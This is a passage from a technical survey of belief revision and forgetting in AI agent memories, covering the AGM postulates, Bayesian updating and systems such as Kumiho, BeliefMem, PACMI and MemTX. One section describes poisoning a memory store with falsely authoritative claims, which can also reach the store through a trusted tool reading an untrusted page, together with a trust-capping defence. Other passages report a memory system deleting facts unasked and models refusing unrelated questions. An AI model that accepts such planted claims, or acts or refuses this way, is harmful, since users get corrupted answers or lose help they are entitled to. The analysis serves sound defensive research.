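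BeliefBank works much like the second version. Its solver treats the model's latest answer as one more weighted sentence, and drops "a pine is a vertebrate" whether that answer came first or last. But a system that judges new answers only by how well they fit its stored beliefs will wrongly reject "a poodle is a dog" if its other entries about poodles describe a bird.

### Claiming the postulates for an agent memory

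Park (2026) presents a memory called Kumiho in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* and claims that it meets most of the AGM postulates. Park's company offers it as a cloud service. Kumiho stores each item, such as a user's favourite colour, as a series of versions that never change once written. A tag marks each item's current version. To revise a belief, the system writes a new version, links it to the one it replaces and moves the tag. The belief base is the content of all the tagged versions.

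Park offers proofs that this procedure satisfies the postulates from Success to Extensionality, along with two of Hansson's postulates for contraction. Kumiho isn't meant to satisfy Closure, since its base is finite. Park also argues that the procedure satisfies the two supplementary postulates, but says these arguments fall short of a proof.

The proofs use a very simple formal language in which each belief is a triple of an item, a property and a value, such as (colour preference, summary, "warm tones"). Any two different triples are logically independent, so "warm tones" and "cool tones" don't contradict each other even as values of the same preference. Consistency is easy to satisfy because no set of these triples is inconsistent.

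Kumiho drops the old preference when it records a new one, but Vacuity requires the system to keep both if they are consistent. When Park describes a similar change of favourite colour, he says that Vacuity doesn't apply because the new belief contradicts the old. The two beliefs contradict each other in ordinary English, but not in the language of the proofs. Adding a rule that each preference has only one current value would make them contradictory in that language too, but the triples would then no longer be independent, and the proofs rely on their independence.

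One of the contraction proofs also has a gap. Hansson's Relevance postulate lets a system remove a sentence only if it helps to imply the one being withdrawn. Kumiho withdraws a whole version at once, including sentences that merely happen to be in it, and Park concedes in the proof that adding such a sentence back "does not by itself restore" the withdrawn belief. Park also allows storing one sentence per item, which would avoid this problem.

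The guarantees also apply only after a language model has turned a statement into a triple and chosen which item to revise. If the model stores "likes cool colours" as a new item instead of revising the existing colour preference, the old preference stays current. Park acknowledges that the formal results don't cover this step.

Park tested the software on 49 scenarios, including rapid sequences of revisions and long chains of dependent beliefs, and it passed them all. This is evidence that the program follows its specification, but it can't show that the specification is right. A real case shows how much the postulates leave out. On 5 February the system stored that a user's favourite colour was blue, and two days later the user corrected this to black. The tag moved as it should, but a later search for the favourite colour returned both versions and ranked blue first, scoring it 4.70 against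 3.27 for black. Park's formal definition excludes superseded versions from what the agent can retrieve, but in practice the system relied on an instruction to the model to prefer the newer memory.

Kumiho also scored 93.3% on LoCoMo-Plus, a test of 401 questions about long conversations, compared with 45.7% for the best published alternative. Park reports that the benchmark's creators repeated the test and got a figure in the mid-80s. These scores are evidence that Kumiho is good at finding relevant memories, but the test doesn't measure whether it revises them correctly.

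### Weakening a belief without dropping it

AGM treats a belief as something an agent either has or lacks. With degrees of belief, a report can count against a sentence without removing it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a sentence are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief held at 0.8 has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The rule is:

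new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the sentence is true) / (probability of the report if it is false)

Suppose a source that is right 75% of the time denies the stored belief. The chance of a denial is 25% if the belief is true, because the source must be mistaken, and 75% if the belief is false. The denial therefore multiplies the odds that the belief is true by 0.25/0.75, or one third, which lowers them from 4 to 1.33. A probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, so the new degree of belief is 1.33/2.33, or about 0.57.

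A store that followed Success would now contain the denial, while one that ignored the report would keep the sentence's probability at 0.8. Bayes' rule lowers that probability to slightly above 0.5.

Now suppose the same report arrives again, copied to another website. The copy adds no new evidence, so the belief should stay at 0.57. If the system counts the copy as an independent report, it divides the odds by three again, to 0.44, and the belief falls to 0.31. A store that labels a sentence true when its belief in it is above 0.5 would then switch the label to false. A similar error occurred in BeliefBank, whose solver counted several related properties of rats as separate evidence that a rat is a cat.

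To avoid this, the system needs to record where each report came from. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, object to memories that keep only a confidence score, because a drop from 0.85 to 0.55 leaves no record of which facts caused it. If a system at 0.31 later discovers that a report was a copy, it needs such a record to know that it should multiply the odds by three and return to 0.57.

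### Keeping rival conclusions

Three systems from 2026 assign numbers to uncertain memories or new statements. Each system's results come from a single preprint by the people who built it.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, which keeps several conclusions about the same matter. In the paper's example, an agent's requests to an online service keep timing out. If the agent's memory records only "the service has failed", the agent stops using the service and never finds out that the service was only limiting requests temporarily. BeliefMem can store both explanations, each with a probability, and show both to the model.

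A language model reads each observation, writes down the conclusions it supports and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A new conclusion enters the memory with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, so even one with a strength of 0.3 starts at 0.7. When later evidence of strength *e* supports a conclusion with probability *p*, BeliefMem applies a rule called noisy-OR:

new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)

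Supporting evidence of strength 0.6 raises a conclusion's value from 0.7 to 0.88 (1 − 0.3 × 0.4). The system caps the result at 0.99. If the evidence supports a rival conclusion instead, the old conclusion's value drops to 0.25, and the memory archives the previous value.

BeliefMem's update rule is far from Bayes' rule. Contrary evidence lowers both a well-supported conclusion at 0.99 and a weak one at 0.7 to 0.25, however unreliable that evidence is. Noisy-OR also treats repeated evidence as independent, so copies of one report keep raising the number. Liao and colleagues criticise memories that hold a single conclusion because the next temporary error can flip it back. BeliefMem improves on these by keeping the losing explanation visible, but its leading conclusion can flip too. If the service works once, "the service has failed" drops to 0.25, and another timeout with a strength of 0.8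 raises it back to 0.85.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, which asks questions about conversations of up to 35 sessions, and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. On LoCoMo, they scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with that of the correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem averaged 42.4. Mem0, the best rival memory, averaged 41.0 in its published results and 35.2 when they ran it themselves. With GPT-4o, the scores were 42.9 and 39.7.

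On ALFWorld, an agent with no memory completed 22% of the tasks. ReadAgent, the best competing method, completed 54%. BeliefMem completed 59% with all its stored experience and 60% with half of it. In rooms unlike those in its stored experience, BeliefMem did worse with the full memory (54%) than with half (61%).

Replacing BeliefMem's probabilistic memory with single conclusions lowered its LoCoMo score to 22.6 and its ALFWorld success rate to 29%. Mem0 also stores single conclusions and did much better on both tests, so the replacement may have done badly for reasons other than the loss of probabilities. A more direct experiment planted false conclusions in memory, and BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a memory with single conclusions did.

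### When updating by reliability helps

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) asked whether Bayesian updating improves answers. His system, Nous, stores possible values for each attribute of a person or thing, such as someone's employer, with probabilities that add up to 1. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. He compared it with a version that always treated the latest statement as true.

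On 385 questions from three LoCoMo conversations, the simpler version did just as well as Bayesian updating. A language-model judge accepted 72.5% of its answers, against 69.6% for Bayesian updating, and word-overlap scores were almost the same. These conversations rarely contain conflicting statements of different quality, so believing the latest one usually works. Nous also gave every statement the same high reliability. A single statement is then enough to make the value it reports the most probable, as long as that value's prior probability was above about 1%, so Bayesian updating also ends up following the latest statement.

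Singh then had a language model estimate the reliability of each statement from its wording. Statements with words like "confirmed" averaged 0.95, and those with words like "maybe" averaged 0.23. He wrote 60 short scenarios in which statements conflicted or went out of date, and used them to compare four ways of finding the current value. The figures show the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | Bayes with reliability | Latest statement | Most frequent value | Language model reading every statement |
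|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with noise | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Sources of different reliability | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Confident falsehoods, hedged truths | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

Leaving out the last row, which Singh designed to make the method fail, reliability-weighted updating averaged 100%, relying on the latest statement averaged 67%, and the language model averaged 90%. The scenarios are synthetic, and in the first four rows Singh made the confident statements the true ones. The results show that the method works when confident statements are more accurate, but not how often that happens in real conversations.

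The last row also shows how to attack such a store. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", they received an average reliability of 0.96. He therefore limited the trust in each statement by its source:

trust = the lower of (trust in the source, reliability suggested by the wording)

In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and then a source with a trust of 0.2 sent up to 50 false ones. The false reports never changed the belief, but they changed it every time in a store that treated the latest statement as true and in one that relied only on wording.

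The arithmetic behind this result oddly treats a report from a low-trust source as evidence against what it says. If a fact has two possible values, a report with a trust of 0.2 multiplies the odds of what it says by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. Fifty web pages with that trust saying that the database is MongoDB would make the system more confident that it isn't. This is reasonable for a source that is usually wrong, but the quality of most untrusted sources is simply unknown, so their reports should leave the odds roughly unchanged. The arithmetic also helps to explain why the defence reduced accuracy in the conflict scenarios from 100% to 54% when Singh sent true corrections through a source with a trust of 0.3.

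The defence holds only when trust in the false source is 0.5 or lower. It also fails completely if the false claim reaches the store through a trusted tool that has read an untrusted page. To prevent this, the system would have to trace each claim back to its original source. Singh describes this tracing but did not build it. His simulation assigned the trust levels by hand, whereas a real system would have to work out how much trust each source deserves.

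Singh's comparison with another memory system, A-MEM, also calls for caution. He reports a 39-point lead on LoCoMo questions about time, but Liao and colleagues list the same published A-MEM scores under different question types than he does. With their labels, the lead is about 5 points.

### Checking a statement before storing it

Some false entries arise when a model misrecords an accurate source. For example, it may read that Alice graduated in 2012 but store 2015. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tries to keep these errors out of the store. It asks a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the source text supports the proposed entry, and admits the entry if the average rating is at least 0.7.

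Zhang and Li tested ConsistencyGate with Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of statements, half of them deliberately false. Storing every statement would therefore make 50% of the entries false, and choosing at random gave a similar share. On short synthetic texts, ConsistencyGate admitted all the true statements and reduced the share of false entries to 1.2%. Zhang and Li treat this result as an upper limit on its performance, because the same family of models wrote and checked the texts.

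The results on real conversations were much weaker. In the first set, 34.1% of the admitted entries were false, which corresponds to admitting about 29 of the 50 true statements and 15 of the 50 false ones. The gate therefore rejected over 40% of the true statements. In the second set, 36.7% of the admitted entries were false, which corresponds to admitting about 38 of the 41 true statements and 22 of the 41 false ones, more than half.

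In both conversation tests, the researchers had already put the true statements in the memory, and the gate checked new statements against it. The tests therefore never included a case where the memory was wrong and a new statement was right. A gate that rejected anything unfamiliar would also have done well on these tests, but in real use it would have refused real corrections and changes.

Even a perfect gate of this kind would check only whether an entry is faithful to its source. If a website claims that oxygen is green, the gate would accept "oxygen is green" as an entry. ConsistencyGate and Singh's limits on trust therefore address different errors, and a store open to the web would need protection against both.

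### Whether the stored number is a degree of belief

All three systems use numbers that a language model has written. A model can write "0.9" after a sentence as easily as it writes "probably", and the figure may mean no more than that. Liao and colleagues say that BeliefMem's values are confidence scores, "not calibrated probabilities". Singh describes his reliability estimates as nearly binary, so in practice they mostly mark statements as confident or hedged. (A system could also calculate a number from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", but that would need checking too.)

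Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. One can measure it by checking all the entries the store holds at about 0.9 against a reliable source and counting how many are true. If 180 out of 200 are true, the system is well calibrated at that level. If only 130 are true, it is overconfident, because those entries are true 65% of the time rather than 90%.

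An error in the starting figure carries over when the system takes in new evidence. If the system believes a sentence at 0.9 and a source that is right 75% of the time denies it, the belief falls to 0.75. If the correct starting figure was 0.65, the belief should fall to 0.38, and the system should treat the sentence as more likely false than true. Developers could treat every 0.9 as 0.65, but they would have to check that this correction also worked for other subjects and sources, and for numbers the system had already updated several times.

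Liao and colleagues report that as evidence accumulated, BeliefMem gave the true conclusion its highest probability in 87.7% of cases. This tests only ranking, so a store would pass whether it gave the true conclusion and a mutually exclusive rival 0.4 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.98. The second pair adds up to almost 2, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive conclusions can total at most 1. BeliefMem permits such pairs because it stores each conclusion's number independently. By Joyce's argument, these numbers are less accurate than some coherent alternative, whatever the truth is.

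Good calibration is not enough to show that a system's numbers are degrees of belief. If half the sentences in a store are true, a system that gives every one of them 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers do not distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. A poorly calibrated system could still have degrees of belief, as overconfident people do. But if sentences marked 0.9 were true no more often than those marked 0.6, it would be hard to see what the numbers measured.

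We should also check how the stored number affects the model's behavior. Unlike BeliefBank, BeliefMem shows its numbers to the model, and when Liao and colleagues removed them, the LoCoMo score fell from 42.4 to 28.5. A cleaner experiment would keep the stored sentences the same and change only the numbers. If the number for "the service has failed" drops from 0.95 to 0.55, an agent that treats it as a degree of belief should become more willing to try the service again.

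## Withdrawing beliefs and forgetting them

Evidence against a belief can lower its strength, but sometimes the reason for the belief disappears. Suppose a system stored "Ana works in Lyon" after reading a staff directory, then found that the directory described a different Ana. The directory gives no evidence about where the Ana in the stored belief works, so the system should stop believing that she works in Lyon without starting to believe that she doesn't.

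### Four reasons for removing an entry

Withdrawing a belief because its support has failed is a rational change of mind. People who build agent memories call this "forgetting", and they also use the word for several other things.

Expiry can also be a reason to withdraw a belief, if the entry concerns something that ends. "Ana is working from Porto this week" should stop guiding answers next Monday, although it will still be true that she worked from Porto that week. Some memory systems apply a similar rule to every entry. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes MemoryBank, in which each memory fades over time unless something reinforces it, in imitation of human forgetting. But a birthplace doesn't become less certain because nobody has asked about it lately, so fading such an entry only helps keep the memory manageable.

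Dropping entries to save space is always storage management, not withdrawal of belief, because a lack of space is no reason to doubt an entry. *FSFM* (2026) reasonably argues that selective forgetting matters as much as retention when resources are limited.

Deleting a belief on request serves the person who asks. If Ana asks an assistant to forget her diagnosis, her request isn't evidence that she is healthy. European data protection law recognises a right to erasure, so a system may have to delete a belief that is true, well supported and useful.

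The reason for removing an entry determines what should happen to the beliefs that rest on it. If the system withdraws the entry, it should reconsider those beliefs. If it drops the entry to save space, it should keep them, because lack of space is no reason to doubt them. However, it won't be able to trace them if the dropped entry later proves false. If someone requests the deletion, the system may also have to remove other true entries if someone could infer the deleted information from them.

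### Contraction and the recovery postulate

In AGM's terms, withdrawing the belief about Lyon is a contraction. The most disputed postulate for contraction is recovery, which requires that if you give up a sentence and then add it back, you regain everything you lost. With *K* for the old beliefs, ÷ for contraction and + for expansion:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

Hansson used a case similar to this one against recovery. You believe from the directory that Ana works in Lyon, and therefore that she works in France. When you learn that the directory describes someone else, you give up the belief that she works in France, which forces you to give up the belief that she works in Lyon too. Later a colleague mentions that Ana does work in France. You now have a reason to believe that she works in France but none to believe that she works in Lyon, yet recovery requires you to believe both.

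This happens because AGM's belief sets contain everything that follows from them. "Ana works in Lyon" implies "if Ana works in France, she works in Lyon", so your beliefs included that conditional too. Contraction removes as little as possible, and it keeps the conditional because the conditional doesn't help to show that Ana works in France. If you later add back the belief that she works in France, it follows again that she works in Lyon.

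A belief store avoids the problem because nobody writes such conditionals into it. Recovery still has a purpose, because without it AGM's other basic postulates for contraction would let you respond to a doubt about Ana's job by giving up everything you believe apart from logical truths. Hansson's Relevance postulate prevents this for belief bases.

Recovery also gives the right result if the withdrawal was a mistake. If the directory described the right Ana after all, you should again believe what it said about Lyon. A store can undo a withdrawal this way only if it has kept the withdrawn entry.

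### Having no opinion

A system that disbelieves "Ana lives in France" will answer "no" when someone asks whether she lives there, and it may put an address outside France on her parcel. A system with no opinion should say it doesn't know and ask for the address.

BeliefBank labels every sentence it stores as true or false, so it cannot record that the system has no opinion on one. Relabelling "Ana lives in France" as false would commit the system to her living elsewhere. Lowering the weight of a true entry to 0.5 would make the label easier to overturn, but the system would still feed the sentence back to the model as a plain statement. Deleting the entry comes closest to withdrawing the belief, but it would leave no record that the question had ever come up. The next time it did, the system would query the model and store its "yes" or "no".

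A degree of belief of 0.5 also differs from suspending judgement. You can believe to degree 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads because you know how fair coins behave, but someone who has just lost their only evidence about Ana's address has no such basis for a number.

A belief store could have a separate label for facts whose current value is unknown. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype memory called CUPMem that can mark a fact about a user as "unknown-current". If a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the system can retire the entry about cycling and record that their current way of getting to work is unknown.

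### Truth maintenance

Programs could withdraw beliefs in an orderly way before AGM existed. Almeida and Casals point out that the designers of these early programs paid close attention to speed and to handling changes one at a time, both of which later theorists often treated as secondary.

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, from 1979, has a node for each sentence. The node is "in" if the system has a current reason to believe the sentence and "out" if it doesn't. A sentence and its negation have separate nodes, so having no opinion means that both are out. Whenever the program draws a conclusion, it records a justification, a list of the nodes on which the conclusion rests. (A justification can also list nodes that must be out, which allows default assumptions such as "Ana is at work unless something suggests otherwise".) Withdrawing a belief then takes four steps:

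1. The system marks the belief out.
2. It follows the justifications forwards and marks out every belief whose current support included the withdrawn one, then every belief that rested on those.
3. It goes back over the beliefs it has just marked out and looks for another justification whose conditions all hold. If it finds one, it marks the belief in again.
4. It repeats the search until nothing changes.

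Suppose "Ana works in Lyon" supports "Ana lives in France", which supports "send the parcel to France". In one version, her job is the only reason to think she lives in France. In the other, the store also contains "Ana rents a flat in Grenoble", from an unrelated source.

| Stage | "Works in Lyon" | "Lives in France" | "Send the parcel to France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | in | in | in |
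| After marking dependent beliefs out | out | out | out |
| After the search, with no flat | out | out | out |
| After the search, with the flat | out | in | in |

If the system still has the information about the flat, it keeps the same plan, now based on different evidence. Otherwise, it has no belief about where Ana lives and no longer has a reason to send the parcel to France.

Doyle's system has no degrees of belief, so it cannot show that a belief has weakened when it loses one reason but keeps another. Suppose the odds that Ana lives in France start at 1, and the job and the flat each multiply them by 4. The odds are then 16, a degree of belief of 0.94. Withdrawing the job as evidence lowers the odds to 4 and the degree of belief to 0.8. The parcel should still go to France, but a clerk might now want to check the address.

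Marking everything out before restoring anything prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. An agent might read its own plan to send the parcel to France and record the plan as further evidence that Ana lives there. If the system then checked beliefs one at a time, the plan and the address would each count as support for the other, and both would stay in after the belief about the job was withdrawn.

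Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, gives each belief a list of the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. With the flat included, the list for "Ana lives in France" is {job}, {flat}. If the system stops assuming the job, it ignores every set that contains the job but keeps the belief because {flat} remains. If the belief had needed both the job and the flat, its list would have been {job, flat}, and the system would have dropped it. The system can also compare what follows from different assumptions without withdrawing anything. However, the lists can become enormous, since 20 assumptions have over a million possible combinations.

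Both designs depend on recorded reasons, which a language model's bare "yes" doesn't supply. REFLEX did generate reasons, but discarded them after each question.

### Carrying a withdrawal through an agent's memory

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. PACMI stores memories in a graph with two kinds of link, "supports" and "used by". When new evidence arrives, a language model judges how it relates to each candidate memory, and fixed rules limit what the model may decide. If the evidence replaces a memory, PACMI labels that memory "superseded". It then follows the links, labelling any memory that the superseded one supports "needs verification" and any decision that used it "historical only". PACMI keeps the text of all these memories, but their labels affect how high they rank in a search.

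If Ana moves to a job in Porto, PACMI would supersede the Lyon job, flag "Ana lives in France" for verification and mark the parcel plan as historical. As Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, it would do the same even if the store also recorded the flat in Grenoble, because it follows links from the changed memory and doesn't look for other support. Asking for verification is a sensible response to losing one of two supports, but retiring the parcel plan goes too far.

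In a test on 100 invented cases, PACMI answered three questions about each case, covering the current state, the past and an outdated premise. It made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best rival, a memory that links related notes. Nearly all of the difference came from the questions with outdated premises, for which PACMI has a separate check that requires one extra model call per question. Without this check, its accuracy fell from 99% to 83%.

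Following the links made less difference. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model usually saw five entries, including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences for itself. The test also supplied the links, so it can't show whether a model could find them in real conversations. No case had a belief with a second support, so the test can't show whether PACMI would withdraw a belief that still had other support.

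*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that act on their memories. It records which entries each new entry came from. When it withdraws an entry, it revokes every belief derived from it, directly or indirectly, and sets aside summaries and user profiles so that the system can rebuild them from the remaining sources. If the agent has already acted on the entry, for example by sending Ana's parcel, MemTX logs a step to reverse the action if it is reversible. Otherwise, it records that a mistaken action has had an effect outside the system.

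MemTX is stricter than PACMI when a belief has a second support. It lets no descendant of a withdrawn belief stay active, so "Ana lives in France" would become inactive even if the belief about the flat were still in the store. Doyle's justifications record whether a belief needed all its sources or whether one would have been enough, which a "derived from" link doesn't show.

MemTX beat eight other methods with four of five language models, succeeding on 81–96% of 90 tasks, 60 of which contained traps such as outdated or false records. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, it scored 76% and the best other method scored 78%, a statistical tie. In a test of 24 refund cases, MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while the method that scored 78% did so in a quarter of the cases with GPT-5.5. Removing the step that extends withdrawals to other records reduced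 success on the 90 tasks by about 11 points. This effect is larger than in PACMI's test, but some of it comes from the scoring, which counted a task as a success only if the system had made all the required withdrawals.

MemTX also depends on the agent to declare its sources. In one group of harder tests, the agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method, including MemTX, failed every case. GPT-5.5, for instance, copied the text without recording where it came from, so MemTX had no link to follow.

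A more cautious design withdraws beliefs before anyone has shown that their support failed. Tether, from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), makes a memory unavailable as soon as the store contains a newer version of the object it rests on. If someone corrected the phone number in Ana's staff record, Tether would withdraw the conclusions the agent had drawn from the older version until the agent rechecked them. Even if they passed, Tether would withdraw them again at every later reading, and the agent would have to repeat the check each time.

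### Noticing that a memory no longer holds

None of these procedures starts unless the system detects that something has changed. STALE tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without mentioning it, such as the broken leg and the cycling. Each pair of remarks sits in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Chao and colleagues ask three questions about each scenario. First, they ask directly whether, for example, the user still cycles to work. Then they make a request that assumes the user does, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. Finally, they request something that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week.

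Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models tested, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. (Developers have released stronger models since the test appeared in May 2026.) When both remarks concerned the same fact, Gemini answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact. By the tests for belief set out earlier, a system like this has revised its belief only when asked about it directly.

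Adding a memory didn't reliably help. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% with the history in its context and between 5.1% and 17.8% with five existing memory systems. The best of these, LightMem, usually found the newer remark, but even then it failed 99% of the questions that assumed the old fact. When a new remark arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old one for comparison, but marked only 3.3% of these old entries for updating.

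When the user says something new, CUPMem selects which old entries to retire. It also searches related areas of the user's life, so if the user moves, it checks entries about commuting. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68%. It did much better than Gemini on questions with outdated premises (78% and 75% on the two types of conflict) but worse on questions that required it to apply the change unprompted (32% and 43%, against Gemini's 71% and 55%). The same researchers designed CUPMem and the test, so other teams' results would be better evidence.

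Some scenarios in STALE arguably call for suspending judgement instead of forming a new belief. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in their boot. STALE treats this as showing that they no longer live in Portland. But they might have moved to the desert or just be on holiday there, so a careful assistant would ask whether they had moved.

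### Forgetting on request

Deletion requests are easier to notice because the user states them, but current memory systems handle them badly. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 such requests into 50 long invented conversations. Some requests covered a single fact, and others covered a whole category, such as medical information or everything from a certain period. They also made a version of each conversation without the requests, so that a system got credit for forgetting something only if it remembered it in that version.

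No system fully satisfied more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most satisfied none. To satisfy a request, a system had to stop giving the information, resist five kinds of attempt to extract it, keep unrelated facts and still be able to learn new ones. Scores ranged from 7% to 54% on the simpler test of whether a system stopped giving the information when asked directly.

Many requests to forget a fact failed because the system never passed them to the store as instructions. A plain retrieval system saved "please forget my address" as another remark, next to the address. Other systems deleted too much. With one model, a memory system called LangMem deleted facts without being asked, including a street address, and kept only 20% of the unrelated facts tested. A model with the whole conversation in its context can't delete anything, but it can refuse to answer questions about the fact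 it was asked to forget. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often refused questions about unrelated facts too.

Even a perfectly targeted deletion may leave the information recoverable. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) placed 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together reveal them. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. Each secret could be worked out from any of about 16 minimal combinations of messages. These combinations work like de Kleer's sets of assumptions, except that the system has to break every one of them to hide the secret. That would have required removing three messages on average, and never more than five.

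The researchers compared how many secrets a system could still recover through its own search with how many the same model could infer when given all the surviving evidence. In a store of individual messages, after the statement of the secret was deleted, 57–60% of secrets were recoverable through search and 96–99% from the surviving evidence. After the model chose ten more messages to delete, search recovered only 8–11%, so the system appeared to have forgotten, but the model could still infer 41–46% from the surviving evidence. Across all five memory designs, this last figure ranged from 39% to 76%. Deleting a record is also different from withdrawing a belief, because a system can delete a true record of a dinner to hide something else without concluding that the dinner never happened.

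### How deleted beliefs return from the weights

Surviving records are the main risk for private facts, which the model's training text is unlikely to have included. For general knowledge, a belief store with a frozen model has another weakness:

1. The model answers that a poodle is a bird, and the system stores the answer.
2. Someone notices the mistake and deletes the entry.
3. The weights haven't changed, so the model gives the same answer the next time the question comes up.
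4. The store has no entry on the subject, so the system records the answer as new.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this kind of return "backflow". They argue that clearing the memory isn't enough if the model can regenerate what was cleared. Their remedy includes changing the model's weights, which isn't possible if the model is frozen. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that a web search can also bring back what was cleared.

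The problem largely disappears if the weights never held the fact. *Co-LMLM* (2026) trains a model to look facts up in an external memory instead of learning them. After entries were removed from that memory, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on those facts from that of a model that had never had them. But this requires training a model for the purpose, and most belief stores use a model whose weights already hold many facts.

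With an ordinary frozen model, the system needs a record of the withdrawal that stops the belief from coming back. The method in *Agentic Unlearning* includes a list of blocked memories, but it identifies them by number. If the model produced a blocked sentence again, the system would presumably give it a new number, and the list wouldn't block it.

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that restricts who can restore a forgotten fact. LEDGER files each fact under a heading, such as the database that a payments service uses. When a user asks it to forget a fact, it erases the present and past values and leaves a "tombstone", which shows that something under that heading was deleted but not what. The user can restore the fact by stating it again, but the model cannot, because LEDGER never lets the model's own statements set a value. Nothing can therefore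 enter the list of facts from the model's weights alone. In tests on invented coding histories, no deleted value reached the answering model when the user's request only described the fact.

This rule wouldn't work for BeliefBank, because its entries are the model's own answers. BeliefBank would have to block particular sentences, which requires storing those sentences or something that identifies them.

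| | Plain deletion | Withdrawal that keeps the sentence | Tombstone without the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the model's old answer from re-entering? | No | Yes, if the system recognises rewordings | Only by blocking a whole heading or source |
| Can the system report what it used to believe? | No | Yes | No, only that it deleted something |
| Main cost | The same mistake can return | Storage, checks on new entries, and a copy that someone could extract | Lost answers, and a sign that there was something to hide |

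When the system changes its mind, it should keep the old sentence rather than delete it. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) argues that a withdrawn belief should stay out of answers about what is true now, but that the system needs it to answer questions about what changed. If users ask both kinds of question equally often, a store that can only contain or omit a sentence will be wrong half the time. PACMI's test also supports keeping the sentence, since a method that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past. The record should also show why the system withdrew the belief. *MoM* (2026) has separate operations for replacing a value and for marking it as wrong, so "Ana used to work in Lyon" can remain a good answer if she changed jobs, but not if the belief came from the mix-up with the directory.

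Marking a belief as invalid has no effect unless the search takes the mark into account. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems that keep contradicted facts but mark them as invalid. None enforced the mark by default, so a revoked fact could rank above its replacement and lead the agent to take an unsafe action.

The block must also let some sentences through. If Ana does take a job in Lyon, a new contract should restore the belief, but the frozen model repeating its old answer should not. The system therefore has to compare where a new sentence came from as well as its wording, and asking twice must not count as new evidence. MemTX failed at this in some of its harder tests. It correctly rejected an outdated entry, but the agent tried again, and by then the entry no longer counted as late. With three of the five models, retrying defeated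 the check for outdated entries in every method tested.

Keeping "a poodle is a bird" out of the store doesn't stop the model from generating it. The system can add the withdrawal to the context, for example as "there is no good evidence that a poodle is a bird", but the answer then depends on whether the context overrides the model's weights. The system can't do this for a secret that Ana wanted deleted, because the reminder would disclose the secret.

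## When the store and the model disagree

Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match will name Argentina as champions unless its context mentions Spain's win. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use this example to explain why a model should usually follow its context when facts have changed, but they add that it should also resist false statements that someone has slipped into the prompt. Researchers call both situations knowledge conflicts because the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. A stored correction always creates such a conflict, since it is needed only when the model would otherwise answer wrongly.

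### How a corrected store can give the old answer

Suppose a store contained "Argentina are the men's world champions" and a user corrected it after the final. The store now marks that sentence as outdated and holds "Spain are the men's world champions" as its replacement. The system could still answer "Argentina" because of a fault at any of three points:

1. **Writing to the store.** Someone asks who holds the World Cup. The search doesn't connect this wording with the entry about champions, so the system asks the model without any stored beliefs in the context. The model answers "Argentina", and the system stores that as a new entry.
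2. **Filling the context.** The system searches the store but retrieves the outdated sentence, either alone or next to its correction.
3. **Answering.** The context contains only the sentence about Spain, and the model answers "Argentina" anyway.

The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, but the repairs differ. A developer can find the fault by checking what the store held and which sentences reached the model. At the first point, BeliefBank's solver uses the fixed factor λ to weigh the model's answer against the rules and other stored answers. This determines what the store contains, but not what happens at the other two points.

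### An outdated entry beside its correction

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested the second point in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* with a benchmark of numbered, invented facts. They told the model in the prompt that a statement with a higher number was newer and replaced any older one it contradicted. One statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one named Thomas Kyd, so the right answer in the test was Kyd.

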